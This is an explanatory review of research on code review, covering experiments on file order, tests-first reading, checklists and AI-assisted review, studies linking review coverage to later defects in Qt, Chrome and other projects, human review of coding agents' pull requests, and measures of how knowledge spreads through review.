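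Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which the tool displayed the parts of each large change. They expected reviewers to work more efficiently if the tool kept related parts together, such as a function and the code that calls it. In one group, 18 people each reviewed one large change in a good order and another in a poor order. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the poor one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another group, where the tool could also split up files, the median was higher with the good order, but the average was slightly higher with the poor one.

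The researchers could not tell whether order matters, because they had fewer than the 60 participants they had calculated they needed. Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, 23 of them while reviewing code in a poor order, so those who struggled most with a poor order may be missing from the results.

### The file at the end of the list

GitHub and the review tool Gerrit list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Bacchelli (2022) cites a study in which more than half of reviews began with the file shown first. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation was modest (−0.20) and doesn't establish whether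 reviewers missed anything in the later files.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 106 people, 72 of them software developers. Each reviewed a change made up of five files of similar length, two of which contained a defect. In one, customers at membership level 2 did not get the discount described in the file's documentation. In the other, a missing "break" statement made customers in Britain pay too much for shipping. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first and which came last, and renamed the files so that the list always looked alphabetical.

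When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 people (61 percent) found its defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The chance of finding the defect was therefore 41 percent lower when the file came last. The paper's figure of 64 percent is the drop in the odds, which are the number who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. People also found the shipping defect more often when its file came first (52 percent, compared with 43 percent when last), but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to show that position matters for one kind of defect and not for another.

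Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. Afterwards, 73 percent said that the position of the discount defect had not influenced whether they found it.

Developers in general are more suspicious of alphabetical order. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10 percent thought it was the best order. About 64 percent were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs. But people who misjudge how a file's position affected a review they have just finished are unlikely to judge its effect on reviews in general well.

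Rahman, Codabux and Roy also looked for the effect in project histories. In *Does Order Matter* (2026), they examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked whether the next pull request to touch each file included a bug fix to it. It did for 56.7 percent of files in first position and 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth. The average position of files that needed a fix differed from that of the other files by a tiny 0.044 standard deviations.

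This does not contradict the experiment, because the measure is very rough. It treats any commit whose message contains a word such as "fix" or "error" as a bug fix, and any such bug as one that the earlier review should have caught. More than half of all files were counted as having a missed bug. Position is also partly a measure of size, since a file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files. The project data suggest that any lasting harm from alphabetical order is small on average, but the experiment shows that it can be large for a particular defect.

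### Tests first, and checklists

Most changes to a program's behaviour should include changes to its tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. Some developers recommend reading the tests first because they show what the code is meant to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 92 people (93 according to the abstract) complete 154 reviews of two changes to an open source version of Pac-Man. The researchers had planted functional defects and maintainability issues in both the tests and the main code. Some reviewers saw the tests first, some saw the main code first, and some saw only the main code. Those with both could switch between them at any time.

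| Share found | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional defects in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability issues in the tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Functional defects in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |

Reviewers who read the tests first found more than twice as many defects in the tests, but fewer than half as many maintainability issues in the main code. Reviews took about seven minutes in either order, and neither the difference in time nor the other differences in the table were statistically significant. Reading the tests first seems to have shifted reviewers' attention without increasing it, as alphabetical order did in the five-file experiment. A team that worries about weak tests could use the method, but it shouldn't expect reviewers to find more bugs in the main code.

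Checklists also direct attention, and people have long recommended them to reduce mental load. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared unguided reviewing with using a checklist and with using a guided checklist that also told reviewers how to proceed. About 70 people took part, most with little or no experience of code review. The ordinary checklist helped more in a complex review and the guided one in a simple review, but the researchers found no strong relationship overall between guidance and performance. The Swiss research magazine Horizons presented the result more positively, as evidence that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. That may be true for beginners, who have the most to gain from being told what to look for.

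### Comments that are already there

In most review tools, reviewers can see each other's comments, whereas scientific journals usually ask referees to judge a paper separately, partly so that they don't influence one another. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested whether a visible comment steers the next reviewer towards similar bugs and away from others. Each of 85 people reviewed one of two short Java changes, each with three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs.

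In one change, the comment warned that the program would crash if it received an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this, because they expect the code that supplies the value to have done so. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't. In the other change, the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers usually look for, and it made no significant difference.

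The researchers concluded that comments work as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that they work as reminders is good, although it comes from a single type of bug, but the evidence against distraction is weaker. In the change with the empty value, 14 of the 17 reviewers without a comment found the unrelated bug (82 percent), compared with 14 of the 21 with one (67 percent). The experiment was too small to show whether that drop was due to chance. Its results are compatible with anything from a 90 percent fall in the odds of finding the unrelated bug to a doubling of them.

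*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, most of them about maintainability. The developers completed 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but presented it as the work of an AI.

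On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues ChatGPT raised. Their final reviews listed more issues than those written without help (11.8 on average, against 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. The median developer found 50 percent of the planted issues with or without help. ChatGPT's own reviews had identified 42 percent on average. If developers had still found half of the planted issues independently of ChatGPT, the combined share would have been about 71 percent, by the same formula as for two human reviewers.

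The missing 21 points could mean that ChatGPT and the developers tended to find the same issues. But the developers who began with ChatGPT's review also commented mostly on the places it had already marked, while those without help chose more varied places. Psychologists call it anchoring when people stay too close to the first information they receive. In one program, ChatGPT had missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16, and a developer who trusted its list had little reason to look for other bugs.

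*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) summarises this result by calling an AI review "counterproductive" as a starting point. That is too strong, because developers with ChatGPT's help found as many of the planted issues as those without it. But they did not get the benefit that a second reviewer should have brought.

The AI reviews did not save time either, even when they identified every planted issue. Developers who received the complete review usually reported all of the issues, but they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest saving. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which would probably leave fewer serious bugs for an anchored reviewer to miss. The complete-review condition is a better guide to the effect of a very good tool,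 and in that condition the AI's help made the reviews better but not faster. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, so that the reviewer searches for problems independently.

### Who took part

Few participants in these experiments were students. The larger problem is that most people who opened an online experiment either did not finish it or did not take it seriously enough for the researchers to include them.

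| Experiment | Opened or started it | Included | Main occupation of those included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 92 | 50 | 42 software developers |
| Fregnan and colleagues | 372 | 106 | 72 software developers |
| Spadini and colleagues, tests first | 232 | 92 | 56 developers, 15 students |
| Spadini and colleagues, visible comments | 243 | 85 | 57 programmers |

The people who remain are probably more motivated than the average developer. In the jEdit experiment, those who gave up had less practice in reviewing and had done worse on the small change. Baum and colleagues could also compare online and supervised settings, because one company's whole development team took part in a quiet room, one person at a time. The team found 43 percent of the defects, compared with 36 percent for online participants, and worked a little more slowly. The gap is small enough to suggest that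 online experiments are a reasonable substitute for supervised ones, at least for comparing conditions.

Participants in these experiments reviewed unfamiliar code that contained far more defects than usual, and they had no author to question. All of these conditions are unrealistic for a trusted colleague's change, but some are less so for an agent's change, since the developer who submits the code may be unable to explain it. None of the experiments used changes written by coding agents, but the limits on memory and attention are the reviewer's, so there is no obvious reason for them to disappear when the author changes. Large changes spread over many files would strain those limits further.

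### Approving agents' changes again and again

A reviewer who sees dozens of changes by agents might also start to read them less carefully. People who repeat a task many times without finding a problem can become less alert to one, an effect called habituation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The sample contained 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025.

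Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews. Many of the other reviews only left comments, without approving the change or asking for revisions. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. When reviews were ordered by how many the reviewer had already done, comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that most of the extra time was waiting, and that reviewers spent less time reading.

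Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, they may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit because the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before.

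That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection. But a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong will approve the change without commenting. If agents' code improved during 2025, careful reviewers would have approved more and commented less, which matches the observed trends. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality and cannot establish the cause.

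They tried to rule out other explanations. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but the changes could still have become easier or better. For each reviewer, the number of reviews already done predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two increase together, so they are hard to separate. Experience could also raise approval by improving the code, not only by forming habits, because a developer who has worked with an agent for months may write clearer instructions and give it only the tasks it does well.

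The comparison with human authors has a similar weakness. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But if developers were handing their easy tasks to agents, the work left to people would have become harder on average, and reviewers would have approved less of it without changing their standards. The comparison also did not follow the same reviewers over time, because only 26 had enough data on agents' changes in both periods.

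Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, which would be easy precautions even if habit turns out not to be the cause. To test whether it is, researchers could give each reviewer a long series of agents' changes in random order, with as many known defects in the later ones as in the earlier ones. Reviewers who had become less attentive would find a smaller share of the later defects, while those who had only learned to trust good code would approve more of the sound changes and still catch the faulty ones.

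## Mined project histories: review coverage, participation and later defects

To learn whether review leaves released software with fewer defects, researchers have turned from studying planted defects to studying project records. The review tool Gerrit labels each merged change with the identifier of its review, and the project's later history includes defect fixes, so researchers can check whether code that had less review needed more fixing.

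*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) was the first study to use project histories to link modern code review to later defects. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that weak review is associated with up to five extra defects in one part of a program. When Krutauz and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2020, most of that link disappeared.

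### How the study of Qt, VTK and ITK worked

McIntosh and colleagues studied three open source projects, Qt (a framework for building applications), VTK (a 3D graphics toolkit) and ITK (an image analysis toolkit). They rejected Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2 percent of Android's changes and 14 percent of LibreOffice's to a review. For each of four releases, two of them of Qt, they treated every directory of code as a component and counted its post-release defects, meaning those that developers fixed in the six months after the release. They counted a change as a fix if its commit message included a defect number and a word such as "bug" or "fix".

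Review coverage is the share of a component's changes that have a review in Gerrit. If the checkout code of the online shop had ten changes and eight of them had a review, its coverage would be 0.8. To measure review participation, the researchers calculated three more shares for each component:

- changes that only their own author approved
- changes that reviewers approved faster than 200 lines an hour, counting from upload to approval
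- silent approvals (comments from automated tools did not count)

The speed measure catches only the most obvious cases of hasty review. If a reviewer approves a change the next morning after a 30-second glance, the measure counts it as carefully reviewed because nobody records when the reading began.

A 2016 extension of the study added reviewers' expertise, for which Krutauz and colleagues describe two measures. The first is the number of changes to a component that none of its major authors wrote or approved, where a major author is someone who had made at least 5 percent of the component's changes. The second is the number of earlier changes to the component that the reviewer had written or reviewed.

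Code also fails for reasons that have nothing to do with review, so the researchers added other factors that earlier work had linked to defects. These were the component's size, its complexity, the number of defects fixed before the release, the number of lines recently changed, how widely those changes were scattered over its files, and how many people had written it. They counted minor authors, who had each made fewer than 5 percent of the changes, separately. They then fitted a regression of the form

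defects = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ.

Each x is one of the factors, and its β estimates how the number of defects changes with that factor while the others stay the same. Regression can't separate the effects of two factors that nearly always rise and fall together, so the researchers kept only one of any pair with a rank correlation above 0.7. They also dropped every factor that did not significantly improve the fit, which removed most of them. The final coverage model for Qt 5.0.0 contained coverage, earlier defects and minor authors.

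### The estimated extra defects

To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers set every factor to its median, to represent a typical component, and then varied one review measure at a time.

| Release | Review measure | Value | Estimated post-release defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | coverage | below 0.6 | 1 |
| Qt 5.0.0 | coverage | below 0.06 | 2 |
| VTK 5.10.0 | coverage | below 0.29 | 1 |
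| Qt 5.0.0 | share approved only by the author | from 0.16 | 1 |
| Qt 5.0.0 | share approved only by the author | from 0.84 | 5 |
| Qt 5.1.0 | share approved too fast | from 0.1 | 1 |
| Qt 5.1.0 | share approved silently | from 0.13 | 1 |
| both Qt releases | share approved silently | above 0.71 | 2 |
| Qt 5.0.0 | share approved silently | above 0.9 | 3 |

The researchers rounded the regression's positive fractional estimates up to the whole numbers in the last column to give the worst case. An estimate of one defect may therefore mean 0.05, and an estimate of five means more than four. The thresholds mark where the estimate crosses a whole number, so falling below 0.6 coverage doesn't necessarily make a sudden difference to a component.

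Five post-release defects in one component would still be a lot for Qt 5.0.0, where only 254 of the 1,339 components had any and about 95 percent had fewer than five.

Review coverage was statistically significantly associated with later defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. The study's raw counts, which are not adjusted for other factors, are just as mixed.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect |
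|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Qt 5.1.0 was the only release in which fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects than the others. It was also one of the releases where review coverage dropped out of the regression, so the other factors apparently accounted for the difference.

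To study participation, the researchers used only components with full review coverage, so that a lack of review could not be mistaken for a lack of discussion. This left too few VTK components to analyse. Silent approvals were significant in all three remaining releases, the study's most consistent result. Approval by the author alone was significant only in Qt 5.0.0, and hasty approval only in Qt 5.1.0.

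Some of the code least discussed in review was in components that keep programs written for Qt 4 working, where more than 90 percent of changes had no discussion. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the team had shifted its attention to newer features. If so, the people who wrote and tested that code may also have taken less care, and better reviews alone might not have removed the extra defects.

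### Tracing a bug back to one change

Two other groups looked at single changes instead of directories, using an algorithm called SZZ. For each line that a bug fix removed or altered, SZZ finds the earlier change that last touched it and labels that change "bug-inducing". If a developer at the online shop fixes a bug in the line that rounds refunds, SZZ labels the previous change to that line as bug-inducing.

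Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, applied SZZ to 27,270 reviewed changes merged at Mozilla in 2013. SZZ labelled 54 percent of them bug-inducing. They also found that the reviewers' workload and experience, and the number of developers involved, were associated with whether a review had missed a bug.

Every change in that study was reviewed, so the study can't show what happens without review. In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, Bavota and Russo (2015) compared reviewed and unreviewed changes in part of Android, in LibreOffice and in Scilab, a program for scientific computing. They counted a change as reviewed if Gerrit recorded at least one reviewer other than the author.

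| Project | Reviewed changes that induced a bug | Unreviewed changes that induced a bug | Odds ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 81 of 1,602 (5%) | 8,322 of 31,761 (26%) | 3.98 |
| LibreOffice | 147 of 5,337 (3%) | 2,547 of 45,763 (6%) | 2.08 |
| Scilab | 129 of 2,499 (5%) | 15 of 134 (11%) | 2.20 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that an unreviewed change induced a bug by the odds for a reviewed one. The LibreOffice ratio matches the counts, but the Android counts give a ratio of 6.7. For Scilab, the paper elsewhere lists 243 unreviewed changes, not 134. Unreviewed changes had higher odds of inducing a bug in all three projects, but only the LibreOffice estimate, about double the odds, has no such discrepancy.

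In two of the three projects, reviewed changes with fewer reviewers were also more likely to introduce a bug. Reviewed code also scored as more readable on a formula based on features such as the length of names and the number of loops.

SZZ labelled more than half of the reviewed changes at Mozilla as bug-inducing, but only 3 to 5 percent in the other three projects. Differences in what each research team counted as a bug fix probably explain part of this gap, which is surely too large to come from reviewer quality alone. About 80 percent of the changes extracted from Mozilla's history had an issue tracker number, and Kononenko and colleagues ran SZZ on all of those. Bavota and Russo used only issues that the tracker classified as bugs and recorded as closed and fixed. The Mozilla figure may be closer to the share of changes whose lines someone later edited, whether or not to fix a bug.

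Kononenko and colleagues checked SZZ's output for 100 changes by hand. Of 429 links from a fix to an earlier change, 39 (9 percent) led to edits of layout, comments or blank lines, which can't have caused a bug. They did not test whether the earlier changes in the other 91 percent had caused the bugs. SZZ also misses omissions, the most common kind of logic error at Aetna. If the shop's developer fixes refunds by adding a check for negative prices, the fix removes no lines, so SZZ can't trace it to an earlier change.

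Random mistakes of this kind would blur the difference between reviewed and unreviewed changes, but systematic mistakes could create a difference where none exists. A large change has more lines that a later fix might touch, so SZZ will blame it more often. An old change has also had more time to be blamed. If a project reviewed few changes soon after it adopted Gerrit and more later, its unreviewed changes would be older on average and would look worse for that reason alone.

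The label "unreviewed" is also uncertain. McIntosh and colleagues rejected two projects, Android and LibreOffice, because so few of their changes had a linked review. A missing link doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since another developer may have reviewed it by email or in a private system.

### Trivial changes and risky code

Projects may skip review for trivial changes, such as spelling corrections. Such changes would seldom cause bugs, so a comparison that ignored this would make review look less useful than it is. Bavota and Russo compared the amount of code that reviewed and unreviewed changes affected. In LibreOffice the median was 1,571 lines for unreviewed changes and 2,075 for reviewed ones, and in Scilab it was 427 and 699. Unreviewed changes in both projects were more likely to induce bugs despite affecting less code. In Android the unreviewed changes were larger, at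 1,731 lines against 1,155, so size could explain some of the difference in bug risk there.

A more serious problem is that risky code attracts more review, as in the Chromium data on vulnerabilities. Suppose the shop's payment code reaches review with 20 defects and careful reviewers find 12, while the page of opening hours arrives with 4 and is approved without comment. The payment code is then released with 8 defects and the opening hours with 4, so a simple comparison would associate careful review with twice as many defects, even though it removed most of those in the payment code. Controlling for size and earlier defects helps only as far as those two factors capture how risky the code is.

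Other differences can exaggerate the benefit of review. Nine of the Qt 5.0.0 components with the most defects make up a subsystem called QtSerialPort, where coverage never exceeded 0.1. Developers began it before Qt adopted Gerrit and wrote many of its basic features in an area for experimental code, where review rules were lax. Experimental code would probably have had more bugs than the rest of Qt even with full review.

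*Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) compared clean files in Qt with files that would later have defects and, separately, with files that had already had them. Only the first comparison bears on whether weak review lets bugs through, because in the second, reviewers could have been reacting to a file's earlier defects.

### The reanalysis of Qt and the test on Chrome

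Krutauz and colleagues got the Qt data from McIntosh and followed the procedure of the 2016 version. They then applied the same procedure to six releases of Google's Chrome browser, which, like Qt, is large and written mainly in C++.

They compared how much of the variation in defects the models explained with and without the review measures (the adjusted R², where 1 means all of it). Removing the review measures lowered the figure from 0.62 to 0.61 for Qt 5.0 and from 0.66 to 0.64 for Qt 5.1. For Chrome 40 it stayed at 0.58. The associations that remained were those that defect research had already established. Components had more defects after release if they had more before release, were larger, or had been written by more people.

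The effects of the review measures were also unstable. The typical length of a discussion was among the strongest predictors in both Qt releases but was not significant in Chrome. Hasty reviews dropped out of the original model for Qt 5.0 but were among the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1. Even with the original data and procedure, Krutauz and colleagues got a fit of 0.62 for Qt 5.0, where McIntosh's team had reported 0.69, and 0.66 for Qt 5.1, where the team had reported 0.46. They attribute the differences to the step in which a researcher decides which of several correlated factors to keep, because two careful people can choose differently. They discussed the results with McIntosh, who did not think that review measures would explain more than the traditional ones.

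The reanalysis did not test some of the original findings. It did not measure coverage, and Chrome requires a review of every change anyway. The Chrome regression also excluded silent approvals, the most consistent predictor in the 2014 study, because they were too closely correlated with other factors.

Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, which doesn't require discarding correlated factors. It is a diagram in which each factor is a point and arrows connect the factors that help to predict one another. An algorithm learned the arrows from the data. The network also shows the smallest group of factors needed to predict defects. Once those are known, the others add nothing. For Qt and Chrome combined, that group was earlier defects, component size and minor authors. In the Chrome releases, a component had a 25 percent chance of a post-release defect if it had no minor authors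 and a 76 percent chance if it had at least one.

In the combined network, review measures were connected to defects only through other factors. For example, components with more silent approvals tended to have had more earlier defects, which in turn predicted later ones. In two of the separate releases, the connection was direct. In Qt 5.0, the chance of a defect was 5.6 percent for components with no silent approvals and 42.3 percent for those with two or more. In Chrome 39, it was 18 percent for components with fewer than 10 reviews and 70 percent for those with 36 or more. Both measures are counts rather than shares, and components that change often collect more reviews of every kind, including silent ones, as well as more bugs.

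The network is not a causal model, and Krutauz and colleagues say they did not try to establish causes. The algorithm can also point an arrow in the wrong direction. For example, it drew one from problems raised in review to the number of minor authors, but it is more plausible that minor authors submit code with more problems.

Review may still affect defects despite the lack of a direct link. If careless reviews in March let bugs into the shop's code and developers fix most of them before the June release, those bugs count as earlier defects. A model that holds earlier defects constant will then leave much of the harm from those reviews out of its estimate of review's effect, because that harm is counted as a property of the code. The tiny drop in explained variation doesn't rule out an effect either, since a factor that is correlated with the others can have a real effect and still add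 little to a prediction.

The reanalysis is strong evidence against the specific 2014 estimates, such as five extra defects where authors approved their own changes. It is much weaker evidence against the general idea that unreviewed code has more bugs, which it did not test and which Bavota and Russo's comparison supports.

### Coverage when agents write the changes

In the GitHub projects studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the level for people's pull requests, which was steady at about 14 percent. The paper contrasts this with the finding by Yu and colleagues that individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less as they gained experience. Both trends could be real, because coverage (whether anybody reviewed a change)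 can rise while participation (how much they did) falls. In the same GitHub data, agents' pull requests drew less discussion per changed line than people's and merged several times faster, which fits this explanation.

Coverage also depends on who counts as a reviewer. 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5 percent of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. The researchers found that agents' changes were independently reviewed more often than people's if that developer counted as a reviewer, and less often if the developer counted as the author.

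Measured review coverage can depend heavily on whether the developer who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer. In an invented example, agents and people each write 100 pull requests at the online shop. A colleague reads 45 of the agents' pull requests, only the prompting developer reads another 40, and nobody reads the other 15. A colleague reads 78 of the pull requests that people wrote. Coverage of the agents' pull requests is 85 percent if the prompting developer counts and 45 percent if not, compared with 78 percent for people's.

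The older studies can't settle whether to count the developer who prompted an agent as a reviewer of its code. Bavota and Russo didn't count the author as a reviewer, and McIntosh's team treated approval by the author alone as no review, reasoning that authors already believe their code is ready. The prompting developer didn't write the code and may well doubt it. But they did write the task description, and if they left out a requirement, such as handling refunds, they are unlikely to notice that the code lacks it too. A study could avoid the problem by reporting separately the changes that only the prompting developer read.

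How researchers treat automated comments matters more now. McIntosh's team excluded them because they did not start a conversation among the developers. Without that rule, a researcher studying a project where an AI tool comments on every pull request would count hardly any changes as approved without discussion.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed activity up to June 2026 in the open repositories of leading AI projects, whose developers were early to use agents heavily. They found that the projects were producing more code and that people were writing fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for the accounts of automated fleets.

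Comments per line is a poor substitute for review coverage. If an agent solves a problem in 1,000 lines that a person would have solved in 500, and the reviewer makes ten comments either way, the rate halves even though the reviewer was just as active. The rate would also fall if agents made fewer mistakes that deserved a comment. In both cases reviewers may still lack time, because reading 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour takes five hours, compared with two and a half for 500 lines.

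Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly instead of counting reviews. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work that depends on it would stop. The audits would check whether somebody understands the change, which older studies took for granted and which neither high review coverage nor a long comment thread guarantees.

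Repeating the older analyses on agents' changes would mean redefining some other factors too. If one agent's account wrote 30 percent of the changes to a component, it would count as a major author, as if it were an expert on that code. If the same agent worked through developers' own accounts, people who had never opened the component before could count as minor authors, and the number of minor authors was one of the strongest predictors of defects in the Chrome data. A component's apparent risk could therefore change because its developers switched tools. Tracing bugs would also become less reliable if agents often reorganise code, because SZZ would trace faults to the reorganisation that had only moved them.

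A more useful study would compare agents' changes to the same components, some read only by the developer who prompted the agent and others also by a colleague, and count the later fixes to each group. Developers would probably ask a colleague to read the changes that worried them, so the study would need some randomness, such as a tool that requests a second reader for randomly chosen changes.

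## Records of who has seen which code, and what they show about shared knowledge

Companies review code partly so that more than one person knows it. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. Review would also make a second person familiar with each piece of code, so the knowledge was more likely to stay in the company. Bacchelli and Bird also found that knowledge transfer was one of the benefits of review at Microsoft. Review records show who has opened which code, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone learned.

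### Counting the files a developer has seen

Rigby and Bird devised a simple measure in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (2013). They counted the distinct files a developer had edited, then added the files the developer had only reviewed:

files known = files edited + files reviewed − files both edited and reviewed.

Suppose a developer at the online shop has edited 40 files and reviewed changes to 50, including 20 of the files they edited. By this measure, the developer knows 70 files, 75 percent more than they would from editing alone. In the projects Rigby and Bird studied, the increase from review ranged from 66 to 150 percent.

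Rigby and Bird left out changes and reviews that covered more than ten files. Dorner, Mendez and colleagues call that limit arbitrary in *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (2023). But some limit makes sense, because a developer who renames a function in 200 files does not get to know all of them.

Sadowski and colleagues repeated the count at Google for developers in their first 18 months, grouped by how long they had worked there. The median numbers of files edited, files reviewed, and files either edited or reviewed all rose with time. Part of that rise is automatic, since the number of files a person has ever seen can't fall. The more informative result is that developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited. Dorner and colleagues point out that the edited and reviewed files were largely different.

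In Google's logs, developers who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as familiarity with the code grows, and they take the difference as support for the view that review educates people. But reviewers may also examine a newcomer's work more closely, or hesitate to criticise a senior colleague. Authors would also improve through practice, even without comments.

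### Whether authors learn from review

The files-known measure treats opening a file as learning it. A reviewer who reads three changed lines in a file of 2,000 gets credit for the whole file, as does one who approves the change after a glance. The credit never expires, even though people forget. Most changes at Google receive no comment beyond the approval, so for most reviews the log contains no evidence of what the reviewer understood. Dorner and colleagues knew of no evidence that seeing files in review reliably makes developers more fluent in the code. The measure also leaves out some things people learn in review, such as a project's conventions or the reason the team rejected a design.

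*Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review* (Caulo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether review teaches authors by looking at their later pull requests. It studied 728 developers who had opened GitHub accounts in 2015 and had at least 30 closed pull requests by September 2019. Of their 77,456 pull requests, 32,062 had a comment from at least one other person, and the researchers counted each of these as a chance to learn. If review teaches authors, they reasoned, developers with more past reviewed pull requests should have more of their work accepted, have it accepted sooner, and receive fewer and friendlier comments.

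The researchers sorted the pull requests into four groups by how many reviewed pull requests the author had already submitted, from 19 or fewer to more than 110. For most outcomes they used the author's latest five pull requests, to limit the effect of any one unusual result. Authors could also improve by writing more code, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the number of earlier commits (saved sets of edits) instead of reviewed pull requests.

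Authors who had already had more pull requests reviewed did not get more of their work accepted or get it accepted faster. They received more comments in the general discussion, but not on particular lines of code. Caulo and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of learning, because experienced authors may take on harder work without needing more corrections. Acceptance rose slightly with the number of earlier commits when the researchers counted work across all projects, which suggests that practice mattered more than review.

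This is weak evidence that review teaches authors nothing. Caulo and colleagues doubted their own measures and remained convinced that review transfers knowledge. Harder tasks could hide an improvement in skill. The least experienced group included authors with up to 19 reviewed pull requests, so if newcomers learned most from their first ten, that learning would have happened within this group. The study also tested only what authors learn from comments, whereas the files-known measure is about what reviewers learn from reading other people's code.

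### How far information could spread

Knowledge might also spread beyond the two people in a review, if the reviewer mentions it in a later one. Dorner and colleagues calculated how far information could spread this way at the travel search company Trivago, the music service Spotify, and Microsoft. They collected four weeks of reviews from each company, in late 2019 or early 2020, and linked everyone who had taken part in the same review.

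The order of reviews affects how far information can spread. Suppose Ana and Ben finish a review on Monday, and Ben begins one with Cara on Tuesday. Ana's knowledge can reach Cara through Ben, but Cara's can't reach Ana by the same route because the Monday review has closed. An ordinary network diagram, with a line between any two people who have worked together, would overstate the spread because it ignores this order. Dorner and colleagues therefore used a time-varying hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several people and exists only while the review is open. They then used an algorithm to find everyone each person's information could reach.

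The researchers assumed that participants remember everything from every review and pass all of it on in every later review, and that the information travels only through review.

| Company | People | Reviews | Share of people the median participant could reach | Highest share anyone could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | 364 | 2,442 | 72% | 85% |
| Spotify | 1,730 | 22,504 | 72% | 85% |
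| Microsoft | 37,103 | 309,740 | about 30% | 71% |

The median participant at Microsoft could reach 11,645 people through chains of reviews, and Dorner and colleagues had expected much smaller numbers. At Trivago, the shortest route between two people typically went through three reviews, and the fastest typically took five days. The figures were four reviews and less than a week at Spotify, and seven or eight reviews (the paper gives both numbers) and about two weeks at Microsoft. Reach stopped growing after two weeks at Trivago and Spotify and after three at Microsoft, so studying a longer period would probably not have changed the results much.

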